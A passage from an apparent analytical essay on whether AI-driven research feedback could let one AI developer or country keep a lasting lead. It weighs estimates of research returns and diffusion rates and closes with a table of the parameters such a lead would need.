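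The return to research, r, may also be lower than it looks. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used for AI coding grew 100-fold in six months. If research effort is now growing more than threefold a year, r is lower and the threshold is higher.

The threshold would be easier to meet if AI did all of the research, because more efficient software would let the same chips do proportionally more research. Acceleration would then continue whenever r was above 1. The threefold estimate implies an r of exactly 1, and the tenfold estimate implies an r well above 1. Cunningham and colleagues also cite Forethought's work on returns to software research, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, which estimates that past software progress would not have sustained an acceleration without additional feedback of this kind. If research also needed more chips for experiments, r would have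 to exceed a threshold higher than 1.

An acceleration might also end quickly. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that can pick only the low-hanging fruit. Suppose that training an AI model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that process's computing needs to zero, total efficiency would only double.

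Faster progress in software might not spread to the rest of the economy either. AI can easily check whether a change makes an algorithm more efficient, so it might become very good at this work without getting much better at less well-defined work. The leader would then pull ahead in software without the rapid economic growth that Davidson's argument requires.

In a note from METR (2026), two of the paper's nine authors call its estimates "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. In a METR survey from August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20% that the growth rate of effective compute, which combines computing power with algorithmic efficiency, would triple by 2029. The median among people with strong forecasting records was 8%.

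Reinvestment therefore already helps the leaders, but probably isn't yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration by itself. Claude's share of the work at Anthropic grew so quickly in 2026 that this judgement could soon be out of date. Followers can use AI in their research too, so stronger feedback favours the leader only if the leader's AI remains better than theirs or the leader can run more AI than they can.

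### The values a lasting lead would need

The first two rows of the table affect how long a follower needs to catch up, and the third affects whether the leader's advantage compounds. The last three rows come from Davidson's argument about whole economies.

| Parameter | Value that favours a lasting lead | Best available evidence | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion rate | Lower than the growth rate the follower could reach alone | 10.6% of the gap a month in Gan's model, fitted to assumed lags | Very high, because no AI leader has halted while others watched how fast followers caught up |
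| Follower's own research | Much slower than the leader's | 13% of the leader's speed in Gan's model; Chinese developers have very roughly a tenth of the computing power | High, because a follower's progress doesn't reveal how much it learned from others |
| Returns to research | Total feedback strong enough to sustain acceleration | About 9% more productivity per index point, against a threshold of 15%, according to Cunningham and colleagues | High, because plausible inputs move the threshold below 9% |
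| Doubling time of physical capital | About a month for one company with a nine-month monopoly; eventually a couple of years or less for a country | Davidson's estimate of about a year once AI matches human workers | Very high, because no economy has ever grown that fast |
| Share of world output | More than half, for a country or a bloc | About 25% for the United States; more than half with its allies | Low for today's shares, high for what AI would do to them |
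| Ability to block leaks | Near-complete control over sales, publications, staff and model access until the leader is far ahead | Safeguards and chip rules that have probably delayed some AI followers by a few months; Britain's failed export bans | High, because nobody has tested secrecy in a project where AIs do the research |
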